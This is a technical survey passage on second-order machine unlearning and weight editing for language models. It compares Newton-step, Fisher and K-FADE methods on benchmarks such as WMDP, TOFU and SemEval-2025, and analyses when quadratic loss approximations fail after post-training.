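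To prove that a Newton step meets this standard, Guo and colleagues need three things. The first is a convex loss with strong regularisation, so that there is a single best set of weights. They use linear models, such as logistic regression, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$.

They also need a limit on the error of the quadratic approximation. They measure this error by the retain gradient left after the step, which would be zero at the retrained weights, and prove that

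$$\|\nabla L_R(w_{\text{new}})\|\le\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ limits the size of each example's gradient, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes. For least-squares regression, $\gamma$ is zero, so the step is exact. Removing $m$ examples in one batch multiplies the bound by roughly $m^2$, while removing them one at a time and recomputing the curvature each time multiplies it by $m$.

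Guo and colleagues also need noise, because the direction of the leftover gradient could reveal the removed example. They add a random linear term to the loss during training, large enough to hide any error within the bound, so the method can't certify a model trained without this term. Each removal adds to the error, and they retrain once the total reaches the bound. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a variant by Sekhari and colleagues that takes one Newton step and then adds noise to the weights.

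Guo and colleagues applied their method to a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. Each removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. But the certificate covered only the linear classifier on top. They treated RoBERTa as public and left it unchanged, and they say their method does not support models with non-convex losses, which include language models.

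Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves a guarantee even when the original and retrained weights are far apart, but its working examples are still regularised linear models. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers long sequences of deletions but still assumes strong convexity. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when the number of weights is large, removing even one example takes at least two Newton steps to guarantee accurate predictions.

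*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, for deep networks, researchers add regularisation to make the loss convex near the current weights. It also analyses how Newton-based guarantees fail when the forget set is not a random sample of the training data. Real requests rarely cover a random sample, because they usually concern one person, publisher or topic. Ren and colleagues describe further methods for non-convex models, many of which add noise during fine-tuning.

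Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, point out that certificates based on a Newton step include the error from unfinished training and can become meaningless when the model is far from convergence. They instead take noisy gradient steps on the retain set and adjust the noise to the example being removed. In their experiments, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples.

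They also use a weaker definition, due to Sekhari and colleagues, which applies the removal procedure to both the original model and one trained without the example, then compares the results. This avoids the need for random training, but the comparison is no longer with the retrained model itself. A procedure that replaced every model with the same useless one would satisfy this definition perfectly, although it would fail Guo and colleagues' definition.

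### Fisher Removal and Fisher Forgetting

An early attempt to use the Newton step on generative language models came from Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*. Their first method, Fisher Removal, replaces the Hessian with a block-wise empirical Fisher matrix $\widehat F$, built from the retain set with the Woodbury recursion, and adds a tunable rate $\gamma$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\gamma\,\widehat F^{-1}\nabla L_F(w).$$

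Their second method, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise proportional to $\widehat F^{-1/4}$, so weights that matter less to the retain set receive more noise. Its formula contains no forget gradient, and the forget set only determines how many times the method adds noise, so nothing directs the edit at the examples to be forgotten.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights on four datasets. They removed 128 training examples, or 256 in two rounds, and compared the results with those from retraining on the remaining examples.

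To measure forgetting they used exposure, which ranks a text $s$ by probability among a set $Q$ of comparison texts:

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|Q|-\log_2\text{rank}(s).$$

The most probable text has rank 1 and the highest exposure. Exposure falls by 1 each time the rank doubles. Gu and colleagues drew 1,000 comparison texts from court documents, so the maximum exposure is about 10. The table gives the changes for the largest GPT-Neo model on Piqa, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

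| Method | Accuracy, 128 removed | Exposure, 128 removed | Accuracy, 256 removed | Exposure, 256 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.33 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.22 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.33 | −0.28 | −6.97 | −5.09 |
| Fisher Removal | −1.36 | −0.79 | −6.08 | −4.77 |
| Fisher Forgetting | −0.60 | −0.00 | −0.63 | −0.09 |

After 256 removals, retraining had raised the typical rank of the forgotten texts by a factor of about 1.2, and Fisher Removal by about 27. Gu and colleagues mark a result as better than retraining when exposure falls further than it does with retraining. That is reasonable if the goal is to suppress the texts, but it is an error if the goal is to remove their influence, because the edited model assigns them far lower probability than a model never trained on them would.

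Fisher Forgetting stays closer to retraining, but so would leaving the model unchanged, which scores 0 in every column. Retraining barely changes exposure here, so the test can't distinguish a good removal from no removal.

The results were also unstable. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Fisher Removal reduced exposure by 1.10 after 128 removals, matching retraining, but lost 3.0 points of accuracy. After the second round, accuracy had fallen by 56.8 points.

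It isn't clear how much the curvature contributed to Fisher Removal's results. Gu and colleagues set the damping to 1, and a gradient of length 10 spread evenly over 125 million weights has an average squared entry of $8\times10^{-7}$. At that scale $\widehat F$ is almost exactly the identity, and Fisher Removal becomes gradient ascent at five times the learning rate of the gradient-ascent baseline. Yet the baseline often did more damage despite its lower learning rate, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm.

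They also tested memorised text by training the 125-million-weight GPT-Neo on medical transcripts until it reproduced 16 of the test passages from their first ten tokens. Retraining took almost 16 hours, and the retrained model reproduced none of these passages. Fisher Removal left 4 after 26 minutes, and gradient ascent left 8 after 4 seconds. Fisher Removal therefore overshoots retraining on exposure but falls short of it on recitation. Fisher Forgetting also left 8, which suggests that undirected noise is enough to disrupt some word-for-word recall.

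### The K-FADE algorithm

K-FADE, the method that McKinney and colleagues used for the comparison of curvature estimates described earlier, starts from output suppression. Instead of adding a penalty for KL divergence on the retain set, it sets a fixed limit. For a small edit, the divergence is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set. With $g$ as the forget gradient, the problem becomes

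$$\max_{\delta}\ g^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta^{\top}G\delta\le\alpha^2,$$

and its solution is

$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^{\top}G^{-1}g}}\;G^{-1}g.$$

This points in the same direction as the Newton removal step when $G$ stands in for the Hessian. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the forget set into $K$ parts, one for each step.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC on the retain set at the current weights, add damping and invert it.
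3. Compute the average gradient of the forget loss on the next part.
4. Take the step above, then return to step 2 with the new weights.

Two of the paper's formulas have a minus sign that would make the forget set more likely. The algorithm correctly adds the step.

Dividing by the square root makes the predicted KL divergence $\alpha^2/2$ for every step, regardless of the gradient's length and, to a good approximation, the damping. McKinney and colleagues found that this made repeated steps more stable and avoided retuning the step size each time. But it discards the removal formula's information about how far to move. The edit is as large for data that barely influenced the model as for data that influenced it strongly, so the developer has to choose $\alpha$ another way.

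McKinney and colleagues use the ordinary training loss as the forget loss when they want to approximate retraining. For suppression, they use a margin loss, the logarithm of the odds against the correct token. If that token has a probability of 0.99, the training loss has a slope of only −0.01 with respect to its logit, while the margin loss has a slope of −1. The margin loss therefore still has a large gradient on text the model predicts almost perfectly, but this gradient no longer measures how strongly that text influenced the weights during training.

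They edit only the feed-forward layers, and sometimes only a few of those.

### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. According to *TULIP* (2026), it has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. There is no retrained model to compare against, so the benchmark tests whether the knowledge is suppressed.

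McKinney and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights. They took four steps on biology papers and four on cybersecurity texts, refitting EK-FAC each time. The retain set was 4,000 passages of encyclopedia text, plus 4,000 harmless cybersecurity passages for the last four steps. They edited the feed-forward weights in only four layers and used one GPU.

They compared K-FADE with two established methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, and ELM trains the model to respond to forbidden topics with harmless, coherent text. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score chat responses out of 10. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token from the original model over responses to 30,000 everyday instructions.

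| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppress the hazardous answers about equally well. Assuming the model either recalls an answer or guesses, K-FADE cuts the share of biology answers it recalls from 52% to 7%. K-FADE's MMLU score is within the margin of error of RMU's. K-FADE does clearly better in the last column, changing ordinary responses a little over half as much as RMU does. The instructions that prompted these responses were not in the retain set, so the protection extended beyond the text used to fit the curvature.

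However, an average can hide severe damage on particular topics. When McKinney and colleagues asked the K-FADE model how a virus enters a cell, it repeated the syllable "Ant" with stray brackets. RMU produced similar nonsense when asked to summarise passages about smallpox and Ebola, and ELM failed on simple programming questions. A model trained without the hazardous papers would still have learned basic biology from other sources and would answer normally. McKinney and colleagues call scores near random guessing a poor proxy for unlearning quality. A little further fine-tuning also reverses the suppression.

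### Matching a retrained model on invented authors

Removal is easier to test when the forget set is part of a short fine-tuning run, because retraining without it takes little compute. *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark of this kind, with 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. A developer fine-tunes one model on all the authors and a reference model on all except those to be forgotten, then edits the first model to match the reference.

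The benchmark's main measure, Forget Quality, is based on each question's Truth Ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. A lower ratio means that the model gives relatively more probability to the correct answer. Forget Quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the Truth Ratios of the edited and reference models across all the questions about forgotten authors. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Values near 1 count as good forgetting.

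The p-value greatly exaggerates small differences and depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 11 percentage points, Forget Quality is about 0.02 with 400 questions but about 0.2 with 200. A high value means only that the test found no difference in this one statistic. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also finds that the result depends strongly on whether the correct answer is the original or a paraphrase.

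McKinney and colleagues applied one K-FADE step, with K-FAC, to Llama-2-7B. The table gives their results for forgetting 10% of the authors (400 questions) and adds the approximate gap that each p-value implies. Model utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. ROUGE measures how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct answer. SOUL is an earlier method that uses a diagonal curvature estimate, and SimNPO is a recent first-order method.

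| Model | Forget Quality | Implied gap | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| SOUL | $6\times10^{-14}$ | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

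K-FADE comes much closer to the reference on Forget Quality than the other methods do, with little loss of overall utility. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO scored 0.63.

The reference reproduces the answers about retained authors almost perfectly, with a ROUGE score of 0.98, but the K-FADE model scores 0.52. That is not much higher than the reference's 0.41 on authors it wasn't trained on, so the edit destroyed much of what the model should have kept. Overall utility doesn't reflect this loss because most of its nine scores hardly changed. K-FADE's score on the forgotten authors, 0.32, is also below the reference's, so the edit overshoots on generated answers even though it matches the reference on the Truth Ratio.

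Some of the K-FADE model's answers are incoherent. McKinney and colleagues asked which genre the invented author Hina Ameen writes in. The reference model answered "horror", which is fluent but wrong, while the K-FADE model produced a garbled name followed by "Hina, Hina, Hina". McKinney and colleagues acknowledge a significant loss of fluency on forgotten topics and say that much work remains before the method matches retrained models.

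They also used the retrained reference to choose the step size. They tried a range of sizes and reported the run with the highest product of Forget Quality and utility, but ran SimNPO and SOUL with default settings. A developer without a retrained reference couldn't compute Forget Quality, so couldn't choose the step size this way. Testing the size that the removal formula prescribes, with its factor of one ninth, would show whether the method can approximate retraining without using the reference.

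TOFU is also a favourable case for the theory. The forget set belongs to the last stage of training, and the model trains repeatedly on a small dataset until it can reproduce the answers almost word for word. These results therefore provide little evidence about removing a document from the pretraining data.

### A diagonal version in a shared task

SemEval-2025 Task 4 was an unlearning competition in which teams had one hour to make a language model forget invented documents, invented personal details and real documents from its pretraining data. In *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Kudelya and Shirnin (2025) used a Newton-type step that needs less computation than a full Newton step because it estimates only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix on the retain set. They divided each entry of the forget gradient by the matching diagonal entry plus damping. They applied the update to LoRA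 adapters, then continued with Sophia, an optimiser that also uses a diagonal curvature estimate.

If the forget gradient is the gradient of the ordinary training loss, the printed update has the wrong sign and would train the model further on the forget set. K-FADE's formulas have the same problem.

The task score in the table combines recitation and question answering on both the forget and retain sets. The membership score measures resistance to a membership-inference attack. The overall score is the average of these two scores and MMLU accuracy. All scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. All three settings used a model with 7 billion weights.

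| Method | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher, aggressive | 0.118 | 0.0 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| Diagonal Fisher, balanced | 0.182 | 0.0 | 0.482 | 0.221 |
| Diagonal Fisher, conservative | 0.280 | 0.0 | 0.483 | 0.254 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |

The conservative setting preserved general knowledge, but the aggressive one fell below the competition's minimum MMLU score of 0.371. All three scored zero on the membership test, so there is no sign that the method hid which examples it had removed. Gradient ascent has the highest overall score in this table even though it reduced MMLU almost to chance, so that average is a poor measure of whether a model is usable. For comparison, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the entry that came second among 26 teams, with a task score of 0.944 and an overall score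 of 0.487.

Kudelya and Shirnin did not test the Fisher step and the Sophia stage separately, so their results don't show what the curvature contributed. The competition's organisers also couldn't compare any entry with a fully retrained model because, as they explain in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), that would have meant repeating the pretraining.

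## Testing the quadratic model on a post-trained model

Optimal Brain Surgeon and the Newton-type step both rely on a quadratic model of the loss around a given set of weights. Post-training moves the weights to a point where the retain loss may have a nonzero gradient and where its curvature may differ from the curvature matrix the developer saved. The edit can also be too large for any quadratic model to be accurate. These three problems need different fixes, and a developer can tell them apart by evaluating the loss a few times.

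### Three errors in one prediction

Let $w_0$ be the base model's weights, $w$ the weights after post-training, and $v=w-w_0$ the fine-tuning drift. A developer who measured the Hessian $H_0$ at $w_0$ and now changes $w$ by $\delta$ predicts that the retain loss will rise by $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H_0\delta$. With $g$ and $H$ as the gradient and Hessian at $w$, the true change is

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H_0\delta}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{g^{\top}\delta}_{\text{gradient}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\delta^{\top}(H-H_0)\delta}_{\text{stale curvature}}+\underbrace{R}_{\text{third order}}.$$

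The gradient error is zero if stationarity holds. The stale-curvature error is zero if the developer measures the Hessian again at $w$. The remainder $R$ is there even with a fresh Hessian, because the curvature keeps changing along the edit. If the Hessian changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|\tfrac12\delta^{\top}(H-H_0)\delta\big|\le\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|v\|\,\|\delta\|^2,\qquad |R|\le\tfrac{\rho}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3 .$$

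In the worst case, stale curvature therefore causes more error than the third-order terms whenever the drift is more than a third as long as the edit. Approximations such as K-FAC add another error of the same form as the stale-curvature term.

### The two-weight example after drift

In the two-weight network, with weights $(1,2)$, deleting the first weight and compensating with the second changed the weights by $(-1,+1)$ and raised the retain loss by 0.5. If post-training leaves the retain loss with a gradient of $(0,0.5)$, raising the second weight by 1 adds another 0.5, so the standard update raises the retain loss by 1.0, the same as deletion alone. Including the gradient in the minimisation changes the update to $(-1,+0.5)$, which raises the retain loss by 0.875.

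Now suppose instead that the gradient is zero but the true Hessian has become

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entry has changed sign, so the second weight should fall when the first goes to zero. The old compensation raises the second weight and increases the loss by 2, twice as much as leaving that weight unchanged. Recomputing the compensation gives the update $(-1,-0.5)$, which increases the loss by 0.875.

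To illustrate the third-order error, we keep the original Hessian and a zero gradient, and add $0.1c^3$ to the loss, where $c$ is the change in the second weight. The standard update then raises the loss by 0.6, compared with a predicted 0.5. If both weights were three times as large, the update would be three times as long and would raise the loss by 7.2, compared with a predicted 4.5. The underestimate therefore grows from 0.1 to 2.7.

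| Retain loss at the current weights | Deletion alone | Standard compensation | Best compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the formula assumes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of $(0,0.5)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Off-diagonal curvature of −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.875 |
| Cubic term added | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.571 |

A developer who relied on the saved matrix would predict a cost of 0.5 in every row.

### How drift creates a gradient

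Suppose the base model was at a minimum of the retain loss, and the loss is quadratic all the way from $w_0$ to $w$. Then $g=Hv$, and in the example, a gradient of $(0,0.5)$ means that post-training moved the weights by $(-0.5,+1)$, from $(1.5,1)$ to $(1,2)$, and raised the retain loss by 0.25.

For an arbitrary edit, the error from neglecting the gradient can be as large as $2\sqrt{FC}$, where $F$ is the rise in retain loss that post-training caused and $C$ is the further rise that the quadratic model predicts from the edit. If $F$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 0.01, the error could reach 0.063, about six times the predicted rise.

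Optimal Brain Surgeon usually does better than this. Its update makes $H\delta$ zero on every surviving weight, so the gradient error depends only on how far post-training moved the deleted weight:

$$g^{\top}\delta=v^{\top}H\delta=-\frac{v_q\,w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

The error is $-2v_q/w_q$ as a fraction of the predicted loss increase. If post-training changed the deleted weight by 1% of its current value, the prediction is off by 2%. In the example, post-training cut the weight from 1.5 to 1, so the actual loss increase was twice the prediction. This formula requires an exact Hessian. With K-FAC, small blocks or damping, $H\delta$ is not zero on the surviving weights, so their drift adds to the error.

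How many weights change depends on the type of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves at least 70% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often leaves only 5–15% unchanged. A mask restricted to unchanged weights would avoid the gradient error under the assumptions above. However, reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so most weights will have changed since pretraining. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights through PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that the updates spread to more weights as training continued.

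These counts don't measure how far the weights moved, and a weight that didn't move can still acquire a gradient, or have its curvature change, because others moved. In the two-weight network, a drift of $(0,0.5)$ produces a gradient of $(0.5,0.5)$. A developer also can't store the drift compactly as a low-rank matrix, because the reinforcement-learning updates, though sparse, were nearly full rank.

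### Predicted and actual loss after fine-tuning

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the quadratic model over a fine-tuning displacement in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained OLMo-60M, a language model with 60 million weights, on 12 to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of code from the StarCoder dataset at a wide range of learning rates. For each run, they computed $\tfrac12v^{\top}H_0v$ from the actual displacement $v$ and the base model's Hessian $H_0$, and compared this prediction with the measured rise in loss on held-out pretraining text.

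The quadratic model usually overestimated the loss. Its predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates and increasingly too high as the learning rate rose. They were also close for models pretrained on few tokens, but much too high for models pretrained on many. Among models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, the predictions were most accurate for those with the highest peak pretraining learning rates.

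The close match at low learning rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot shows total loss, and the predicted and actual curves must meet as the displacement shrinks to zero. The ratio of the predicted rise in loss to the actual rise would be a stricter test.

The overestimate also contains information about stale curvature. The exact change in loss is

$$L(w)-L(w_0)=g_0^{\top}v+\int_0^1(1-s)\,v^{\top}H(w_0+sv)\,v\;ds,$$

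where $g_0$ is the gradient at the base weights. If $g_0$ is negligible, an overestimate means that the curvature along the path is on average lower than at the start, with the early part of the path counting most. A saved Hessian would then exaggerate how sensitive the model is to further movement in that direction. But Watts and colleagues dropped $g_0$ without testing it separately, on the grounds that long pretraining makes it small. A slight downhill slope at the start could explain part of the gap.

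An overestimate on the retain set would be a safe error, since the edit would do less damage than predicted. On the forget set, it would mean less forgetting than predicted. Neither conclusion applies directly to Optimal Brain Surgeon, because the displacement in this experiment came from fine-tuning. Optimal Brain Surgeon's compensation tends to move the weights in directions where the curvature estimate is too low. In the two-weight example, the predicted loss increase with the stale Hessian was 0.5, but the true increase was 2.

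Differences in the amount of pretraining also limit the comparison. OLMo-60M was trained on 200 to 3,200 tokens per weight. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 40, which is favourable by this measure, but a model with 60 million weights is weak evidence about one thousands of times larger. Watts and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and quantization, not preference optimisation (training a model to favour the better of two answers) or reinforcement learning.

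In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the approximation during pretraining. They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. They then continued training from each checkpoint for another tenth of the run, replacing the loss with its quadratic expansion around that checkpoint. The expansion kept the gradient term and used the Gauss-Newton matrix for the curvature. They evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

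The table shows how long the fall in loss stayed within 10% of the fall in the ordinary run, as a percentage of the full training run. The maximum possible value is 10.

| Batch size | Checkpoint at 10% | Checkpoint at 50% | Checkpoint at 70% | Checkpoint at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

A quadratic can therefore describe a long stretch of training if it starts late in training and includes the gradient. The learning rate fell towards the end of the run, so the weights were probably moving more slowly by then. The training text also came from the same source throughout, whereas post-training changes the data and often the objective.

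Meterez and colleagues also tried a version that made the network linear in its weights but kept the true cross-entropy loss. From the checkpoint at 60%, with a batch size of 64, this version stayed accurate for 1.9% of the run, compared with 0.3% for the full quadratic. Much of the full quadratic's error came from the shape of the loss, which is not quadratic even when the logits change linearly.

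### How far an edit can go

Pruning research had already shown how quickly the approximation fails when an edit is large. Singh and Alistarh deleted weights in one step, without retraining, from an image classifier that started at 76.1% accuracy.

| Share of weights deleted | Accuracy, empirical Fisher | Accuracy, sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.3% |
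| 70% | 48.4% | 48.7% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 5.8% |

Drawing the labels from the model barely changed the results, so the bias of the empirical Fisher does not explain the collapse. Recomputing the inverse matrix several times during pruning improved accuracy even without retraining. Singh and Alistarh say this is because the quadratic model is accurate only near the weights where they measured it.

*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem in three image networks. Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs when it deleted all the chosen weights at once, with no limit on the size of the step. Spreading the deletions over as many as 140 rounds, and recomputing the scores each time, greatly reduced the change in loss. So did adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_q^2$ to each weight's score, which discourages deleting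 large weights and has the same form as damping.

Working in rounds without retraining breaks the stationarity assumption after the first round. Scores that kept the gradient term could therefore preserve the loss better than Optimal Brain Damage. A score using only the gradient did about as well as one that also used curvature. Laurent and colleagues tested these scores without compensation, so their result doesn't show that compensation would work without curvature.

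It is possible to calculate a safe radius in advance, at least in theory. *FishBack* (2026), which concerns edits to a model's activations, gives the condition

$$\|\delta\|\le\frac{\eta\,m}{2C}$$

for the third-order remainder to stay below a fraction $\eta$ of the quadratic term. Here $m$ is the smallest curvature in the directions the edit may use, and $C\|\delta\|^3$ bounds the remainder within some fixed distance. The same algebra applies to weights, but a large model has many nearly flat directions. With $m=10^{-4}$, $C=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the safe radius is $5\times10^{-6}$, so deleting one weight of 0.01 would exceed it 2,000 times over. The condition guarantees accuracy for the worst direction, and most edits will do better. It also covers only the predicted size of the change, and *FishBack* treats the accuracy of the edit's direction as a separate question.

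### Checking a particular edit

A more useful test is to apply a fraction $t$ of the planned edit, measure the loss at $w+t\delta$, and divide the actual change by the predicted change $\tfrac{t^2}{2}\delta^{\top}H_0\delta$. The ratio should be 1. If it isn't, you can identify the error from how the ratio varies with $t$. The next table shows this for the standard update in the two-weight example.

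| Source of error | $t=1$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.25$ | $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $(0,0.5)$ | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Stale curvature | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cubic term | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

As the step shrinks, the ratio of measured to predicted loss change moves further from 1 if the quadratic model neglects a gradient, stays at a constant value other than 1 if the curvature is wrong, and approaches 1 if the error comes from third-order terms. If a constant error remains after refitting the curvature at the current weights, the curvature approximation itself is probably the cause.

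All three errors can occur in the same edit. Measuring the loss at $w-t\delta$ as well helps to separate them, because averaging the loss changes in the two directions cancels the gradient and third-order terms. The developer should use the same text for every measurement, so that differences between samples don't hide a small change, and store the weights with enough precision that rounding doesn't erase the smallest steps. The developer should also repeat the test on each kind of behaviour the edit should preserve, since whether the gradient is near zero depends on the data.

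The size of the gradient is a poorer check, because a sampled gradient is never exactly zero. Suppose the true gradient is zero, the tokens are independent, and the Fisher matrix $F$ matches the variation between their gradients. The average gradient $\hat g$ over $N$ tokens then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{\top}F^{-1}\hat g\big]=\frac{d}{N},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. For a matrix with 6.5 million weights and a sample of 8,192 tokens, this is about 800, entirely from noise. The product $\hat g^{\top}\delta$ is both more relevant and less noisy. For an edit with a predicted cost of 0.01, its standard error under the same assumptions is about 0.0016. The developer should compute it on text that played no part in choosing the edit.

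In *Align, Then Correct*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of the language model Qwen3-4B to 2 bits, then added a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix. Afterwards they estimated the gradient from 8,192 tokens and used it to calculate a Newton-type step. Measured in units of curvature, this step was larger than the correction in every layer, and more than ten times larger in most. Some of its length must be sampling noise, but a low-rank version of the step improved predictions on other text, so part of the gradient was real.

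### Refitting and taking smaller steps

Measuring the curvature again at the current weights removes only the error caused by outdated curvature. It can also take a lot of compute, as the comparison with retraining Phi-1.5 showed. In ZK-APEX, the compensation uses up-to-date curvature from the personalised model, but the mask still depends on the base model's gradient and curvature.

Taking several small steps, with a new curvature estimate before each one, also reduces the third-order error. For a fixed mask, the developer can delete the weights in batches or shrink them all gradually to zero. The quadratic model should be accurate for each step, but the total loss increase can still be large even when the predicted increase for each step is small. If the curvature is constant, $K$ equal steps in the same direction increase the loss by $K^2$ times the amount predicted for one step.

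When McKinney and colleagues used K-FADE to unlearn hazardous knowledge, they took four steps of size 0.002 and four of size 0.005. Even if all eight had pointed the same way, the quadratic model with constant curvature would predict a KL divergence of at most $\tfrac12\times0.028^2\approx0.0004$ on the retain set. The measured divergence on everyday instructions was 0.029, over 70 times as large. The two figures are for different text, and a few badly damaged answers about viruses and hacking raise the measured average. The scaling of the curvature estimate may also contribute to the gap. Comparing the predicted and measured divergence on the retain set would show how much of the gap comes from the approximation.

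### Adding the gradient term

The variant of Optimal Brain Surgeon that Singh and Alistarh derived for a nonzero gradient changes the weights by

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-[H^{-1}g]_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q-H^{-1}g .$$

This update takes a Newton step on the retain loss, then does an ordinary deletion from the point it reaches. In the two-weight example it gives the best change, $(-1,+0.5)$. In their test on a partly trained network, it raised accuracy above the unpruned network's, even with up to about 90% of the weights removed, because it continued the training as well as deleting weights.

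This can be a serious fault for a post-trained model. In the example, deleting the first weight from the base model $(1.5,1)$ with standard compensation gives $(0,2.5)$. Starting from the post-trained weights $(1,2)$ and including the gradient gives the same result, because on a quadratic loss the best point with the first weight at zero doesn't depend on where the edit starts. If the retain loss covers only pretraining text, the corrected update therefore discards everything the model learned in post-training and returns a pruned base model. The retain loss has to include the behaviour that post-training added, and the balance between old and new data then determines how much of the old and new behaviour survives.

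In quantization, the gradient term can help, but not always for the expected reason. *First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds this term to GPTQ, which rounds weights column by column and compensates with the Optimal Brain Surgeon update. At 3 bits, Llama-3 70B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 51.7% to 74.9%, close to the original model's 78.6%, but Llama-2 7B's perplexity on encyclopedia text improved only from 6.38 to 6.33.

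They argue that repeated compensation moves the remaining weights away from a minimum. But GPTQ's layer-by-layer loss is exactly quadratic, so exact compensation leaves no gradient on the remaining weights. Damping leaves a gradient equal to $-\lambda$ times the change in each weight, so their correction may be partly undoing the damping. The paper's formula subtracts the correction, while its algorithm adds it. If damping causes the gradient, adding it is right.

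A developer adapting the method should also apply the correction only to the remaining weights. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm does this, but their general formula uses the full inverse Hessian. In the two-weight example, that formula would change the weights by $(-0.5,0)$ and leave the first weight at 0.5 instead of deleting it.

After the initial correction, Song and colleagues estimate the gradient and curvature again, one block of layers at a time, and update each low-rank correction once with a gradient step. On web text they had not used for calibration, the full method closed 84% of the perplexity gap between the 2-bit Qwen3-4B and the original model, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 51% and 31%. They report that the gradient stage contributed the largest gain. But they were trying to recover the original model's predictions, so they had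 no reason to avoid relearning a forget set.

### Preserving the current model's outputs

K-FADE uses the KL divergence from the current model as the retain loss. This divergence is at its minimum before the edit, so using it removes the gradient error without undoing post-training. It also suits a model trained by reinforcement learning, where there may be no fixed set of target texts for computing an ordinary loss.

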